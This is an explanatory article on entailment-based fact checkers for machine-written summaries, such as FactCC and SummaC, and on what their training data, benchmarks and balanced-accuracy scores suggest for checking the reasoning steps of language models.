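# Entailment-based fact checkers for summaries and what they teach about checking reasoning steps

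## Checking a summary against its source and a step against its premises

An entailment-based fact checker is a program that estimates whether a source text supports a given sentence. Researchers developed such checkers mainly for machine-written summaries of news articles, because summarizing programs often produce fluent sentences with names, numbers or events that are not in the article. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019) cites studies in which up to 30% of the summaries from some systems had such errors. It also introduced FactCC, one of the first of these checkers, which was trained on artificially altered sentences.

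Researchers have since tried the same kind of test on the reasoning steps that language models write before giving an answer. Here the test checks whether the given facts and earlier steps support each new step. How well the lessons from summaries apply to reasoning steps depends partly on what "support" means in each case and on how people score the checkers.

### Entailment and its three labels

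A text entails a sentence if a reader who accepts the text must accept the sentence. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of recognizing this relation automatically. A model receives a premise and a hypothesis and picks one of three labels. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) gave their annotators instructions with an example of each label. The premise is a photo caption, "Two dogs are running through a field."

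- Entailment: "There are animals outdoors." This must be true if the caption is.
- Neutral: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick." This may be true, but the caption does not settle it.
- Contradiction: "The pets are sitting on a couch." The dogs cannot be running and sitting at once.

The example comes from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), a collection of 570,152 labelled pairs that was large enough to train neural networks on the task. About 2,500 crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses from photo captions, without seeing the photos. Earlier collections had trouble with pairs that might or might not describe the same event. A report of a boat sinking in the Pacific contradicts a report of one sinking in the Atlantic if both describe the same event, but is neutral towards it if they describe two. A caption ties both sentences to a single scene, which removes most of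 this doubt. Even with short captions, people often disagreed about what followed from them. When other annotators relabelled 56,941 of the pairs, at least three of the five labels agreed in 98% of cases, but all five agreed in only 58%.

Captions cover a narrow part of English, so Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, collected 433,000 pairs from ten genres, including government documents, fiction, travel guides and telephone conversations. For each premise in this corpus, called MultiNLI or MNLI, writers had to supply one sentence that is necessarily true whenever the premise is true, one that is necessarily false, and one that is neither. Many of the entailment models inside later checkers were trained on SNLI, MNLI or both. Premises in both collections are usually about one sentence long, averaging 14.1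 words in SNLI and 22.3 in MNLI, far shorter than a news article.

In practice, entailment is often judged by a looser standard than the "must" in its definition. The guidelines for the *7th TEXTUAL ENTAILMENT CHALLENGE @ TAC 2011* (2011), a contest organized by the US standards institute NIST, require only that a typical human reader would infer that the hypothesis is "most likely true". The reader may combine the text with background knowledge, as long as that knowledge alone would not support the inference. Korman, Mack and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Textual Entailment*, object that likelihood is the wrong standard. If John entered a raffle with a million tickets, he very probably lost, but the text does not entail that he lost. They propose that a typical reader must be justified in inferring the sentence itself, not merely that it is probable.

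The two standards will usually lead to the same verdict on a single summary sentence, but they can differ a good deal over a chain of reasoning. If each of ten steps is 95% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%.

### Consistency with a source and truth

Kryściński and colleagues define a summary as factually consistent if it contains only statements that the source document entails. The definition does not require the source to be true, so an accurate summary of a false article is consistent even though it is false. A true summary can also be inconsistent, if it includes facts that the source does not entail.

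*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives a real example of a claim that is true but not supported by its source. A BBC article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. The journalist's own one-sentence summary and a machine-written one both placed the election in 2016. The year is correct, but the article does not mention it, so a checker should mark "The London mayoral election is in 2016" as unsupported.

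Maynez and colleagues call any unsupported content a "hallucination". It is intrinsic if the summary misuses material from the article, and extrinsic if it adds material from elsewhere, as with the year 2016. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) matches the two kinds to the NLI labels. The source contradicts an intrinsic error and is neutral towards an extrinsic one. The match is rough, because one of the intrinsic examples in Maynez and colleagues is a summary that calls Goldsmith a "former" mayoral candidate, which they fault because the article does not confirm it. That sounds more like neutral than contradiction. A checker that only has to separate supported from unsupported claims can ignore the difference, since contradiction and neutral both count as unsupported.

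Researchers disagree about whether true additions are a fault. Maynez and colleagues would accept them where background knowledge supports them, and point out that human writers routinely add such details. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SUMMAC*, count them as inconsistent, partly because of the findings of Maynez and colleagues, whose annotators examined summaries of 500 articles. More than 70% of the single-sentence summaries contained a hallucination, and over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. A checker that rejects every addition by such summarizers will rarely reject a true one. The strict rule is harder to justify for a summarizer with more world knowledge, because more of its additions will be true.

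### Shared words

An extractive summary copies sentences from the source, while an abstractive one puts the content into new wording. Most summaries fall in between, and there are several ways to measure how much they copy. *Newsroom* (2018), a collection of 1.3 million summaries, uses two. Coverage is the share of a summary's words that belong to fragments copied from the article. Density is the average length of the copied fragment to which each summary word belongs, with zero for words outside any fragment, so it is higher when the copied fragments are longer. If a ten-word summary contains copied fragments of three and four words, its coverage is 7/10 = 0.7 and its density is (3×3 + 4×4)/10 = 2.5.

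Work on checkers often uses a simpler measure of lexical overlap, ROUGE-2 precision, which is the share of a claim's bigrams (pairs of neighbouring words) that also occur in the source. The original *ROUGE* package (2004) counted bigrams shared between machine summaries and summaries written by people. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) instead counts those shared between a claim and its source.

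In a pair of sentences from Huang and colleagues, the source is "I am having vacation in Hawaii" and the claim is "I am not having vacation in Hawaii". Four of the claim's six bigrams (I am, having vacation, vacation in, in Hawaii) occur in the source and two (am not, not having) do not, so its ROUGE-2 precision is 4/6, or about 0.67. The source does support the claim "My holiday is in Hawaii", but only one of that claim's four bigrams occurs in the source, so it scores 0.25, well below the false claim.

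Word overlap is thus a poor substitute for entailment, though the two may well go together in ordinary summaries, since a sentence copied from the source is usually supported by it. A checker could therefore do well by matching words instead of testing entailment, and Godbole and Jia found signs that all five checkers they tested relied heavily on such matching.

### Balanced accuracy

Suppose a summarizer produces 100 claims, and the source supports 90 of them. A checker that accepts every claim has 90% accuracy but catches none of the 10 errors. Real datasets can be this unbalanced. In the six that Laban and colleagues assembled, the share of consistent summaries ranges from 6.6% to 90.6%. On the dataset with the lowest share, a checker could score above 90% by rejecting everything.

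Most work on checkers therefore reports balanced accuracy, which scores the two groups of claims separately and averages the results:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (supported claims accepted / all supported claims + unsupported claims rejected / all unsupported claims)

The checker that accepts everything has a balanced accuracy of ½ × (90/90 + 0/10) = 50%, the same as guessing. A checker that accepts 72 of the 90 supported claims and rejects 8 of the 10 unsupported ones has a plain accuracy of (72 + 8)/100 = 80%, lower than the first checker's 90%. Its balanced accuracy is ½ × (72/90 + 8/10) = 80%, so this measure ranks the two checkers correctly.

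In this example, each unsupported claim is worth five percentage points of balanced accuracy and each supported claim about half a point, so a few errors on the rare unsupported claims can change the score a lot. A good score also does not mean that most rejections are correct. The second checker rejects 26 claims, but the source supports 18 of them.

The average also doesn't show which kind of mistake a checker makes. On ExpertQA, a set of long answers to questions, Godbole and Jia found that OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo accepted 68% of supported claims and rejected 53% of unsupported ones. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a smaller model with open weights, had the same balanced accuracy with the two figures nearly reversed. It would therefore keep more false statements out of a report than GPT-4-turbo, but would also discard more good sentences.

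Checkers typically output a score between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the cut-off for acceptance. Laban and colleagues choose it separately for each dataset, using examples set aside for the purpose, while Godbole and Jia use 0.5 throughout. Balanced accuracies from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

### The same test for a reasoning step

A step, in the sense used here, is one sentence in a chain of reasoning. Its premises are the given facts and earlier steps from which it is meant to follow. The proposal to check steps by entailment rests on a correspondence between the two tasks:

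| Checking a summary | Checking reasoning |
|---|---|
| Source document | Premises of the step |
| Summary sentence (the claim) | Step |
| Content the source does not support | Inference the premises do not support |
| Consistent summary of a false article | Valid step from a false premise |

*A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) contains a clear example of the last row. A language model gives the population of Texas as 39.53 million and that of California as 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more people. The figure for Texas is wrong, but the conclusion follows from the two figures, so the annotation rules count that step as logically correct. A separate check compares each figure with an outside text. Jacovi and colleagues call this relation attribution, and a chain needs both kinds of support before anyone should rely on its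 answer.

Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, made the correspondence explicit by treating the problem statement as the source and the model's steps as the hypothesis. They extended the kinds of measures others had built for summaries and translations. One of their scores uses an NLI model to compare every step with every sentence of the problem, and subtracts the highest probability of contradiction from 1. It penalizes only contradictions, so a step that the problem neither supports nor contradicts can pass.

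*ReCEval* (Prasad, Saha and colleagues, 2023) uses a stricter test. It splits each step into premise units and a conclusion unit, which the paper likens to the content units used in grading summaries, and uses an off-the-shelf NLI model to estimate the probability that the premises entail the conclusion. A neutral conclusion therefore gets a low score. One example is the step "Gravity causes orbits, so gravity causes moon to orbit earth." The conclusion is true, but the stated premise does not include the fact that the Moon orbits the Earth. This is much like the case of the 2016 election. *ReCEval* also offers a more lenient score, because people leave premises unstated in good reasoning.

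ReCEval's results are promising on artificial errors and much weaker on real ones. Its correctness score had a correlation of 0.89, where 1 would be perfect, with the presence of hallucinated content that a program had inserted into correct chains. On model-written solutions to school arithmetic problems, the best correlation of any ReCEval score with human ratings of overall quality was 0.36. Overall quality covers more than a single type of error, so the two numbers are not directly comparable, but the gap is large.

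*VERDICT* (2026), a method for checking reasoning about images and text, still uses this framing. Its scoring prompt assigns 1.0 to a step that its premises strictly entail and 0.0 to one that contradicts them. A step that is highly probable but needs a small leap gets between 0.7 and 0.9, so whoever sets the cut-off decides the old disagreement over whether entailment means "must be true" or "most likely true".

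Korman and colleagues give a reason to check steps one at a time. Entailment, as ordinary readers judge it, is not transitive. Each line of a long proof may follow obviously from the line before, even though no ordinary reader could see that the axioms entail the theorem. A model trained on readers' judgments should therefore be better at checking a single short step than at checking whether a final answer follows from the original problem.

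A summary mostly restates its source, so a sentence copied word for word is acceptable. A reasoning step that copies a premise is also entailed, but it doesn't advance the argument. Prasad and colleagues therefore also require a step to be informative, which they measure by how much easier it makes predicting the answer. Suppose the premise is "Anna has 3 boxes of 12 eggs" and the step is "Anna has 36 eggs". The step is valid, but its ROUGE-2 precision against the premise is 1/3 because the number it derives, 36, isn't in the premise.

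## FactCC: a checker trained on artificially altered sentences

In *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) used existing entailment models, trained on SNLI and MNLI, unchanged to look for errors in machine-written summaries, and got poor results. FactCC, which Kryściński and colleagues released later the same year, also tests for entailment but was trained on news-article sentences that a program had altered.

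### Ranking summaries with ready-made entailment models

A summarizer can produce many candidate summaries of an article, and it normally outputs the one to which it gives the highest probability. Falke and colleagues tested whether an NLI model could pick a more accurate one. They scored each candidate S as follows:

score(S) = average over the sentences s of S of [ max over the source sentences d of N(d, s) ]

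Here N(d, s) is the model's probability that source sentence d entails summary sentence s. The formula takes the maximum over source sentences because one is enough to support a claim, and the average over summary sentences because each one needs support.

The articles came from CNN/DailyMail, a large collection of news stories with short human-written summaries. In a validation sample of 107 articles, each with at least one correct and one incorrect candidate summary, the summarizer's first choice was incorrect 42.1% of the time. Reranking with two of the five NLI models raised this rate. The best model, a version of the pretrained language model BERT trained on MNLI, lowered it to 28.0%.

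On a separate test set of 100 articles, reranking with ESIM, a model trained on SNLI, raised the share of incorrect summaries from 26% to 29%. Reranking improved 11 summaries and made 14 worse, which is only weak evidence of harm but shows no benefit. Falke and colleagues did not have the BERT model for this test, so its better validation result remains unconfirmed.

A simpler experiment used 373 source sentences, each paired with one correct and one incorrect summary sentence. A model made an error if it gave the incorrect sentence an entailment probability equal to or higher than that of the correct one. Guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. ESIM had the lowest error rate of the five models, at 32.4%, compared with 35.9% for BERT and 16.1% for people.

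One source sentence says that a home built for the former Australian prime minister Malcolm Fraser has opened for inspection a day after his death. The summary sentence says that the home "was built for inspection". All five models gave this incorrect sentence an entailment probability of at least 96%, probably in part because nearly all its words occur in the source. General-purpose language models have since become much better at this ranking test. *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization* (2023) reports that ChatGPT beat the human result.

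### How the program makes training examples

Kryściński and colleagues wanted training data that looked more like summaries of news. Hiring people to label enough of it would have cost too much, and when they tried crowdsourcing a smaller set, the workers disagreed too often for the labels to be usable. They had noticed, however, that most errors in summaries involved wrong names, numbers or pronouns, which a program can imitate. Their program works in four steps:

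1. It picks a random sentence from an article. Paired with that article, the unchanged sentence is an example of a supported claim.
2. It translates the sentence into French, German, Chinese, Spanish or Russian and back into English. The resulting paraphrase is also an example of a supported claim.
3. It alters these sentences to create unsupported claims. It replaces a name or number with another from the same article, swaps one pronoun for another, or adds or removes "not".
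4. It duplicates or deletes random words in supported and unsupported claims alike, so that the checker learns to tolerate the clumsy wording of real summarizers.

In one example, "Charlton coach Guy Luzon had said on Monday" becomes "Charlton coach Bordeaux had said on Monday". The program treats people, places and institutions as a single group of names, so it can replace a coach with a city or a football club.

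The program produced 1,003,355 article-claim pairs from CNN/DailyMail articles, and 50.2% of the claims were unsupported. Kryściński and colleagues then trained a BERT model to distinguish supported claims from unsupported ones. The model receives the whole article along with the claim, because a summary sentence may draw on several parts of the article, or on a pronoun whose meaning depends on an earlier sentence.

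### Results on the original test set

Kryściński and colleagues tested FactCC on 503 claims that they had labelled themselves, taken from the summaries of ten systems. Its balanced accuracy was 74.15%, against 51.51% for the same kind of BERT model trained on MNLI. On the sentence-ordering test from Falke and colleagues, FactCC's error rate was 30.0% and ESIM's was 32.4%, a difference of only about nine of the 373 pairs. People made about half as many errors as FactCC.

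FactCC's lead of almost 23 points over the MNLI model partly reflects that model's disadvantages in the comparison. It was trained on premises of about 20 words but tested on entire articles. Kryściński and colleagues had also removed the neutral pairs from its training data, although many unsupported claims are neutral towards their source.

Utama, Bambrick and colleagues (2022), in *FALSESUM*, later compared models on FactCC's hand-labelled claims. A model trained only on MNLI scored 57.9% when it received the whole article as one input, but 72.1% when it compared the claim with one source sentence at a time. A model trained on MNLI plus 100,000 of FactCC's artificial examples scored 73.9% with the whole article as input. Much of FactCC's advantage therefore seems to come from coping with long inputs. *Looking Beyond Sentence-Level Natural Language Inference for Downstream Tasks* (2020)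 supports this, since a model trained on longer premises outperformed FactCC. Length can't explain all of it, though, because scores stayed below 60% when Utama and colleagues added examples from two other collections with long premises.

The test set also contains few errors. About 85% of FactCC's hand-labelled claims are consistent with their source, so probably only about 75 of the 503 test claims are errors, but accuracy on those claims makes up half of the balanced accuracy.

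A second version of the checker, FactCCX, highlights the relevant passage in the article and the suspected error in the claim. Its balanced accuracy was slightly lower than FactCC's, at 72.88%. Crowdworkers used its highlights while checking 100 claims, and about 92% of their responses rated the article highlights at least somewhat helpful. They worked 21% faster with the highlights. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.16 to 0.25, which is still low. The higher agreement doesn't establish that they became more accurate, because workers who follow the same highlights will tend to agree even where the highlights are wrong.

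### The retest on other summaries

Laban and colleagues retested the method on the SummaC benchmark, six collections of human-labelled summaries. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on FactCC's artificial data. The table shows the balanced accuracy of this model and of a RoBERTa model trained on MNLI. Both models received whole articles.

| Collection | Articles from | Trained on FactCC's data | Trained on MNLI |
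|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC | CNN/DailyMail | 75.9% | 61.3% |
| CoGenSumm | CNN/DailyMail | 63.1% | 57.6% |
| Polytope | CNN/DailyMail | 61.0% | 61.0% |
| SummEval | CNN/DailyMail | 60.1% | 66.6% |
| FRANK | CNN/DailyMail and XSum | 59.4% | 63.6% |
| XSumFaith | XSum | 57.6% | 57.5% |
| Average | | 62.8% | 61.3% |

Training on a million artificial examples raised the average score across the six collections by 1.5 points. FactCC scored lowest on XSumFaith, the summaries that Maynez and colleagues had annotated. Those summaries come from systems trained on XSum, a collection of BBC articles that uses each article's opening sentence as its summary. XSum summaries use much more new wording than CNN/DailyMail ones. Even a simple rule that checks for names missing from the article scored higher on XSumFaith, at 63.3%.

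Unfamiliar articles can explain only part of this. Kryściński and colleagues designed FactCC for CNN/DailyMail summaries, and SummEval consists entirely of them, but the model trained on FactCC's data still did worse on SummEval than the MNLI model.

### Artificial errors and real ones

Two features of the four-step recipe may explain the poor results. Every supported example is a sentence from the article or a back-translation of one, so none combines facts from several sentences, as good summaries often do. The unsupported examples contain only the types of error programmed into the recipe, and because the replacement names and numbers come from the same article, hardly any of the errors are invented facts.

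Goyal and Durrett (2021) compared these artificial errors with the errors of real summarizers in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*. They classified each error by what it concerned (a name or number, an event, or another noun phrase) and by whether it was intrinsic (garbled) or extrinsic (added). In 100 summaries by BART, then one of the best systems for XSum, 60% of the errors were extrinsic.

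Most errors in CNN/DailyMail summaries were garbled descriptions of events, which arise when a system shortens a sentence or merges two. In one summary, two boys were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were actually in a hospital after a trip there. FactCC's program produces almost no errors about events except by swapping pronouns.

Goyal and Durrett then measured how much this mismatch matters. They used FactCC's alterations to make new training data from XSum, so that the articles and the style of summary matched the test. The resulting model had a balanced accuracy of 96.1% on artificial examples held back from training, but only 50.9% on 500 real summaries, about what guessing would score. Another model, whose false training summaries came from the lower-ranked outputs of a paraphrasing program, scored 97.9% on its own held-out examples and only slightly better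 than the first on real summaries, at 54.2%.

The XSum experiment probably makes artificial data look worse than it is, because many of its "supported" training examples were mislabelled. The program started from XSum's reference summaries and treated them as supported, although Maynez and colleagues had found unsupported content in about three quarters of them. The CNN/DailyMail version does not have this problem. There, the same kind of model scored 96.4% on held-out artificial examples and 72.3% on FactCC's real ones, a smaller but still large gap.

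Training on 2,000 XSum summaries with human labels raised the score from 50.9% to 65.6%. A model that also learned which words were wrong, and judged each grammatical link between two words separately, reached 78.7%. The models trained on these labels still transferred poorly to CNN/DailyMail summaries, where the best scored only 55.9%.

Real errors also change as summarizers improve. In *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022) tested nine checkers, not including FactCC, on CNN/DailyMail summaries. The checkers' balanced accuracy was on average about 10 points lower on summaries by BART and similar systems than on summaries by older systems, whose errors were often obvious. FactCC's test claims all come from older systems.

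Artificial alterations can also be detectable without the source. Utama and colleagues trained a model on FactCC's claims without the articles, and it still classified 82% of claims correctly as altered or unaltered, compared with 51% for always guessing the more common label. A phrase such as "Charlton coach Bordeaux" looks wrong on its own. A checker that learns to spot such oddities will do well on other artificial data but may miss errors in real summaries, where the sentences are usually plausible.

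### More natural false summaries: Falsesum

Utama and colleagues designed Falsesum to make false summaries that read like real ones. Their program splits the article and its human-written summary into short phrases describing events and the people or things involved. It blanks out some phrases in the summary, and a language model learns to fill the gaps from a shuffled list of phrases. To produce false summaries, the program removes the correct phrases from the list, so the model has to fill the gaps with something else. A control word in the input determines whether the model should reuse material from the article or invent some.

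One original summary sentence was "Two Pennsylvania judges plead guilty to federal fraud charges." The altered version was "Many of the children face federal fraud charges." The altered sentence is fluent and plausible, and only a reader who knows the article can tell it is false.

Utama and colleagues trained one model on MNLI plus 100,000 Falsesum examples and another on MNLI plus 100,000 FactCC examples. Over four test sets, the model trained with Falsesum data averaged 74.2%, and the model trained with FactCC data averaged 69.0%. Three of the tests used balanced accuracy, and the fourth measured how often a correct summary ranked first. On FactCC's own claims, most of the difference came from claims that overlapped heavily with the article. On those claims, the model trained with FactCC data accepted so many false ones that it scored close to 50%.

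The more natural sentences are more likely to be mislabeled. When Utama and colleagues checked 200 supposedly false summaries by hand, 14% of those meant to garble the article and 19% of those meant to add something new were not false. A language model can accidentally fill a gap with a correct phrase, whereas swapping a number by rule rarely leaves a sentence true.

### Labelled outputs of real summarizers: TrueTeacher

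Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues (2023), in *TrueTeacher*, used errors that summarizers actually make instead of creating them artificially. They trained five summarizers of different sizes, ran them on CNN/DailyMail articles and had a large language model, Google's FLAN-PaLM 540B, label each summary as consistent with its article or not. This produced about 1.4 million labeled examples. Experts who reviewed 100 of the labels agreed with 89.

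These experiments measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a checker scores a randomly chosen supported summary higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one. Random guessing gives 50%. Training an 11-billion-parameter model on the new data as well as ANLI, an NLI collection with paragraph-length premises, raised its average from 82.7% to 87.8%. The much larger model that had labeled the new data scored 84.9%.

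Gekhman and colleagues also compared the methods using 100,000 examples from each, all based on CNN/DailyMail articles. The table gives the average ROC-AUC of the 11-billion-parameter model.

| Training data | Tests on CNN/DailyMail | Tests on XSum |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI only | 81.1% | 85.0% |
| ANLI and FactCC | 84.2% | 81.3% |
| ANLI and Falsesum | 87.8% | 75.4% |
| ANLI and TrueTeacher | 87.9% | 86.0% |

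Falsesum was as good as TrueTeacher on CNN/DailyMail, but it lowered the XSum score by almost 10 points, more than FactCC's cruder data did. More natural errors therefore helped only with summaries similar to the ones the program started from. Only TrueTeacher improved both scores, though by just one point on XSum. It had an advantage there because its summarizers were trained on XSum, so its training examples matched the style of the XSum tests.

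Better labels and more realistic summaries both contributed. With Falsesum's examples and labels, the model averaged 80.8% across all tests. Relabelling the same summaries with FLAN-PaLM raised this to 85.3%. Using TrueTeacher's summaries with labels corrupted to be about as unreliable as Falsesum's gave 85.5%. The full method reached 86.4%.

### Reasoning steps altered by rule

FactCC's training method is easy to adapt to reasoning. A program could alter one step of a correct solution, and a checker could learn to tell altered steps from intact ones. If the premise is "Anna has 3 boxes of 12 eggs", a number swap could change the correct step "Anna has 36 eggs" to "Anna has 12 eggs".

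Some of FactCC's weaknesses should matter less for checking reasoning steps. Its supported examples mostly repeated a source sentence, but a correct step in a worked solution usually derives something new, so a checker would at least train on real inferences. The labels should also be fairly reliable in arithmetic, because changing the result of a correct calculation almost always makes it wrong.

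But the mismatch between programmed and real errors is likely to carry over to reasoning steps. A language model may overlook a case, apply a rule whose conditions do not hold, or assume a fact that the problem does not give. Swapping numbers and adding "not" imitate none of these mistakes. High accuracy on held-out altered steps would therefore be weak evidence of accuracy on model-written reasoning, just as 96% on artificial XSum errors accompanied 51% on real ones. ReCEval's strong results on inserted errors and weaker ones on model-written solutions fit this pattern, but they are only indirect evidence, because its correctness score used a ready-made NLI model rather than one trained on altered steps.

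Developers of step checkers could borrow the test in which Utama and colleagues withheld the source. If a checker can pick out altered steps without seeing their premises, it has learned to spot signs of the alteration, and its score overstates how well it tests inference. A checker couldn't tell that "Anna has 12 eggs" had been altered this way, since nothing about the sentence looks wrong by itself, but many negated steps would probably read oddly.

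The experience with TrueTeacher suggests labelling steps that models have actually written. A program can label calculations by redoing the arithmetic, which is more reliable than asking a larger language model. People or a strong model would still have to judge steps in ordinary prose. Labels from one kind of problem might also be of little use for another, as Goyal and Durrett found when they moved from XSum to CNN/DailyMail.

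## SummaC: comparing one sentence with one sentence

The MNLI model that Kryściński and colleagues tested on whole articles did little better than guessing. Laban and colleagues attributed this to the model having been trained on short premises but tested on long articles. Their checker, SummaC, therefore compares every sentence of the article with every sentence of the summary and combines the scores.

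Schuster, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters*, measured this mismatch in tokens, the words and word pieces that a model reads. The average article in SummaC's test collections has 679 tokens, while the average MNLI premise has 28. Most of an article is also irrelevant to any one claim, whereas nearly all of a premise in NLI training data tends to matter.

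### The score matrix

Laban and colleagues give an example with a four-sentence article and a three-sentence summary. An NLI model estimates the probability of entailment for each of the twelve pairs:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Article sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
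| Article sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest score | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The simpler version of the checker, SummaC-ZS, averages the highest scores, which gives (0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04)/3 = 0.67. ZS stands for "zero-shot", because this version needs no training beyond that of the NLI model. The 0.04 shows that no article sentence supports the third summary sentence. Without that sentence, the summary would score 0.985. When Laban and colleagues gave an NLI model the whole article and the whole summary as a single pair, the model gave a 0.91 probability of entailment, so the summary would have passed most cut-offs despite the error.

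Falke and colleagues had used the same formula two years earlier, with poor results. Laban and colleagues attribute this to the older NLI models. SummaC-ZS had a balanced accuracy of 56.9% on their benchmark with one of those models, and 70.9% with a large pretrained model trained on MNLI. Input length may therefore explain the failure that Kryściński and colleagues reported, but not the poor results of Falke and colleagues.

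### SummaC-Conv: using all the scores

Taking the highest score makes the checker sensitive to single mistakes by the NLI model. Articles in the FactCC test set average 33 sentences. If each irrelevant sentence had a 1% chance of wrongly getting a high score, an unsupported claim compared with 33 of them would have a 28% chance of getting at least one high score (1 − 0.99³³).

The second version, SummaC-Conv, uses all the scores in a column and counts how many fall into each of several bins. With five bins of width 0.2, the first column of the matrix becomes the histogram 2, 0, 1, 0, 1, because two scores are below 0.2, one is between 0.4 and 0.6, and one is above 0.8. The third column becomes 4, 0, 0, 0, 0. The checker multiplies each count by a learned weight and adds the results to score the summary sentence. It then averages the sentence scores, as SummaC-ZS does.

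The real version has 50 bins and so only about 50 weights to learn. Laban and colleagues trained them on 10,000 of FactCC's artificial examples and left the NLI model unchanged. Suitable weights can reduce the effect of an isolated high score or let several middling scores raise the result. But the histogram doesn't record which sentences the scores came from, so it can't show whether two partly relevant sentences together fully support the summary sentence.

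### Results on six collections

The SummaC benchmark combines the six collections on which Laban and colleagues also retested FactCC's method. It has 5,212 test summaries, and each collection has its own cut-off. The table shows balanced accuracy. QuestEval, the best earlier method in the comparison, generates questions from the article and the summary and checks whether both give the same answers.

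| Collection | Whole-document NLI | QuestEval | SummaC-ZS | SummaC-Conv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoGenSumm | 57.6% | 62.6% | 70.4% | 64.7% |
| XSumFaith | 57.5% | 62.1% | 58.4% | 66.4% |
| Polytope | 61.0% | 70.3% | 62.0% | 62.7% |
| FactCC | 61.3% | 66.6% | 83.8% | 89.5% |
| SummEval | 66.6% | 72.5% | 78.7% | 81.7% |
| FRANK | 63.6% | 82.1% | 79.0% | 81.6% |
| Average | 61.3% | 69.4% | 72.1% | 74.4% |

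Both versions of SummaC beat QuestEval on average by a statistically significant margin. They also processed over 430 articles a minute on one graphics processor, compared with 23 for QuestEval. Whole-document NLI processed 6,200 because it needs only one comparison per summary.

The results for Polytope are hard to interpret. Laban and colleagues counted a Polytope summary as inconsistent if it left out important content, which has little to do with whether the source supports what the summary says. Tang and colleagues later relabelled these cases as consistent. Under the original labels, only about 42 of the 634 test summaries are consistent, so the scores are also imprecise.

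On XSumFaith, whose summaries are heavily reworded, SummaC-ZS was less than a point better than whole-document NLI and worse than the simple check for missing names. SummaC-Conv did better, but its score of 66.4% is still weak.

Scores also depend on the age of the summarizers. Tang and colleagues' AggreFact benchmark groups summaries from nine collections by the type of system that wrote them. On CNN/DailyMail, SummaC-Conv scored 78.9% on summaries by the oldest systems and 70.3% on those by BART and similar models. SummaC-ZS fell further, from 76.3% to 63.3%. There was no such decline on XSum, but SummaC-ZS was already close to chance there, at 53.3% for the oldest systems and 56.1% for the newest.

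These figures still rely on a separate cut-off for each dataset. When Tang and colleagues used a single cut-off for the newest CNN/DailyMail summaries, SummaC-Conv dropped from 70.3% to 61.0%. They also found that the best cut-offs were lower for XSum than for CNN/DailyMail, in part because rewording lowers the scores of even supported claims. Reasoning steps usually go further beyond their premises than XSum summaries do beyond their articles, so a cut-off chosen on news summaries would probably reject many sound steps. Developers would need labelled steps to choose a better one.

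### How much of the failure was due to length

The 11-point gap between whole-document NLI and SummaC-ZS includes the effects of both splitting the text and using a different NLI model. The whole-document model was trained on MNLI, while SummaC's was trained on both MNLI and VitaminC, a fact-checking dataset. Laban and colleagues separated the two effects by giving both models the same texts, split more or less finely. In the table, "maximum" is the SummaC-ZS rule and "weights" is SummaC-Conv.

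| Article given as | Summary given as | MNLI, maximum | MNLI, weights | MNLI and VitaminC, maximum | MNLI and VitaminC, weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text | Whole text | 56.4% | – | 72.1% | – |
| Whole text | Sentences | 57.4% | – | 73.1% | – |
| Paragraphs | Sentences | 65.2% | 64.7% | 72.6% | 74.3% |
| Two-sentence blocks | Sentences | 71.2% | 73.5% | 72.5% | 74.7% |
| Sentences | Sentences | 70.3% | 73.0% | 72.1% | 74.4% |

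The MNLI model's results strongly support the diagnosis that long input was a serious problem. Finer splitting raised its score from 56.4% to 71.2%, and the learned weights brought it to 73.5%. Long input was hardly a problem for the other model, which already scored 72.1% on whole texts. With the maximum rule, that model did best comparing each summary sentence with the entire article, and splitting the article lowered its score slightly.

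The improvement may not be due entirely to VitaminC, because the two models also differ in architecture (RoBERTa-large and ALBERT-xlarge). The paper also reports 61.3% for whole-document MNLI in the main comparison but 56.4% in this one, without explaining the difference.

### VitaminC's contrasting pairs

In *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021) built the VitaminC dataset from Wikipedia edits that changed a fact. In one example, an editor updated the sales of Toyota's Prius family from 4.7 million to 5.264 million. Annotators then wrote one claim that only the old sentence supports (sales of less than 5 million) and one that only the new sentence supports (more than 5 million).

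The two versions of the sentence share almost all their words, so a model can't judge both correctly just by checking whether the claim and the evidence are about the same thing. The annotators also avoided copying phrases and numbers where possible, so that supported claims would not share more words with the evidence than false ones. The dataset has about 489,000 pairs, a third of them based on edits the annotators made up.

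Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay tested whether models change their verdict on a claim when the evidence changes in this way. An ALBERT-xlarge model trained on MNLI did so in 63.4% of cases. Training it on VitaminC as well raised this to 89.8% and barely changed its accuracy on MNLI.

VitaminC's premises average only 43 tokens, so the model is very unlikely to have learned to read long articles from them. It may have learned to look for the few words that decide whether a claim is supported, which would also help when most of an article is irrelevant to the claim.

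### Models that read the whole source

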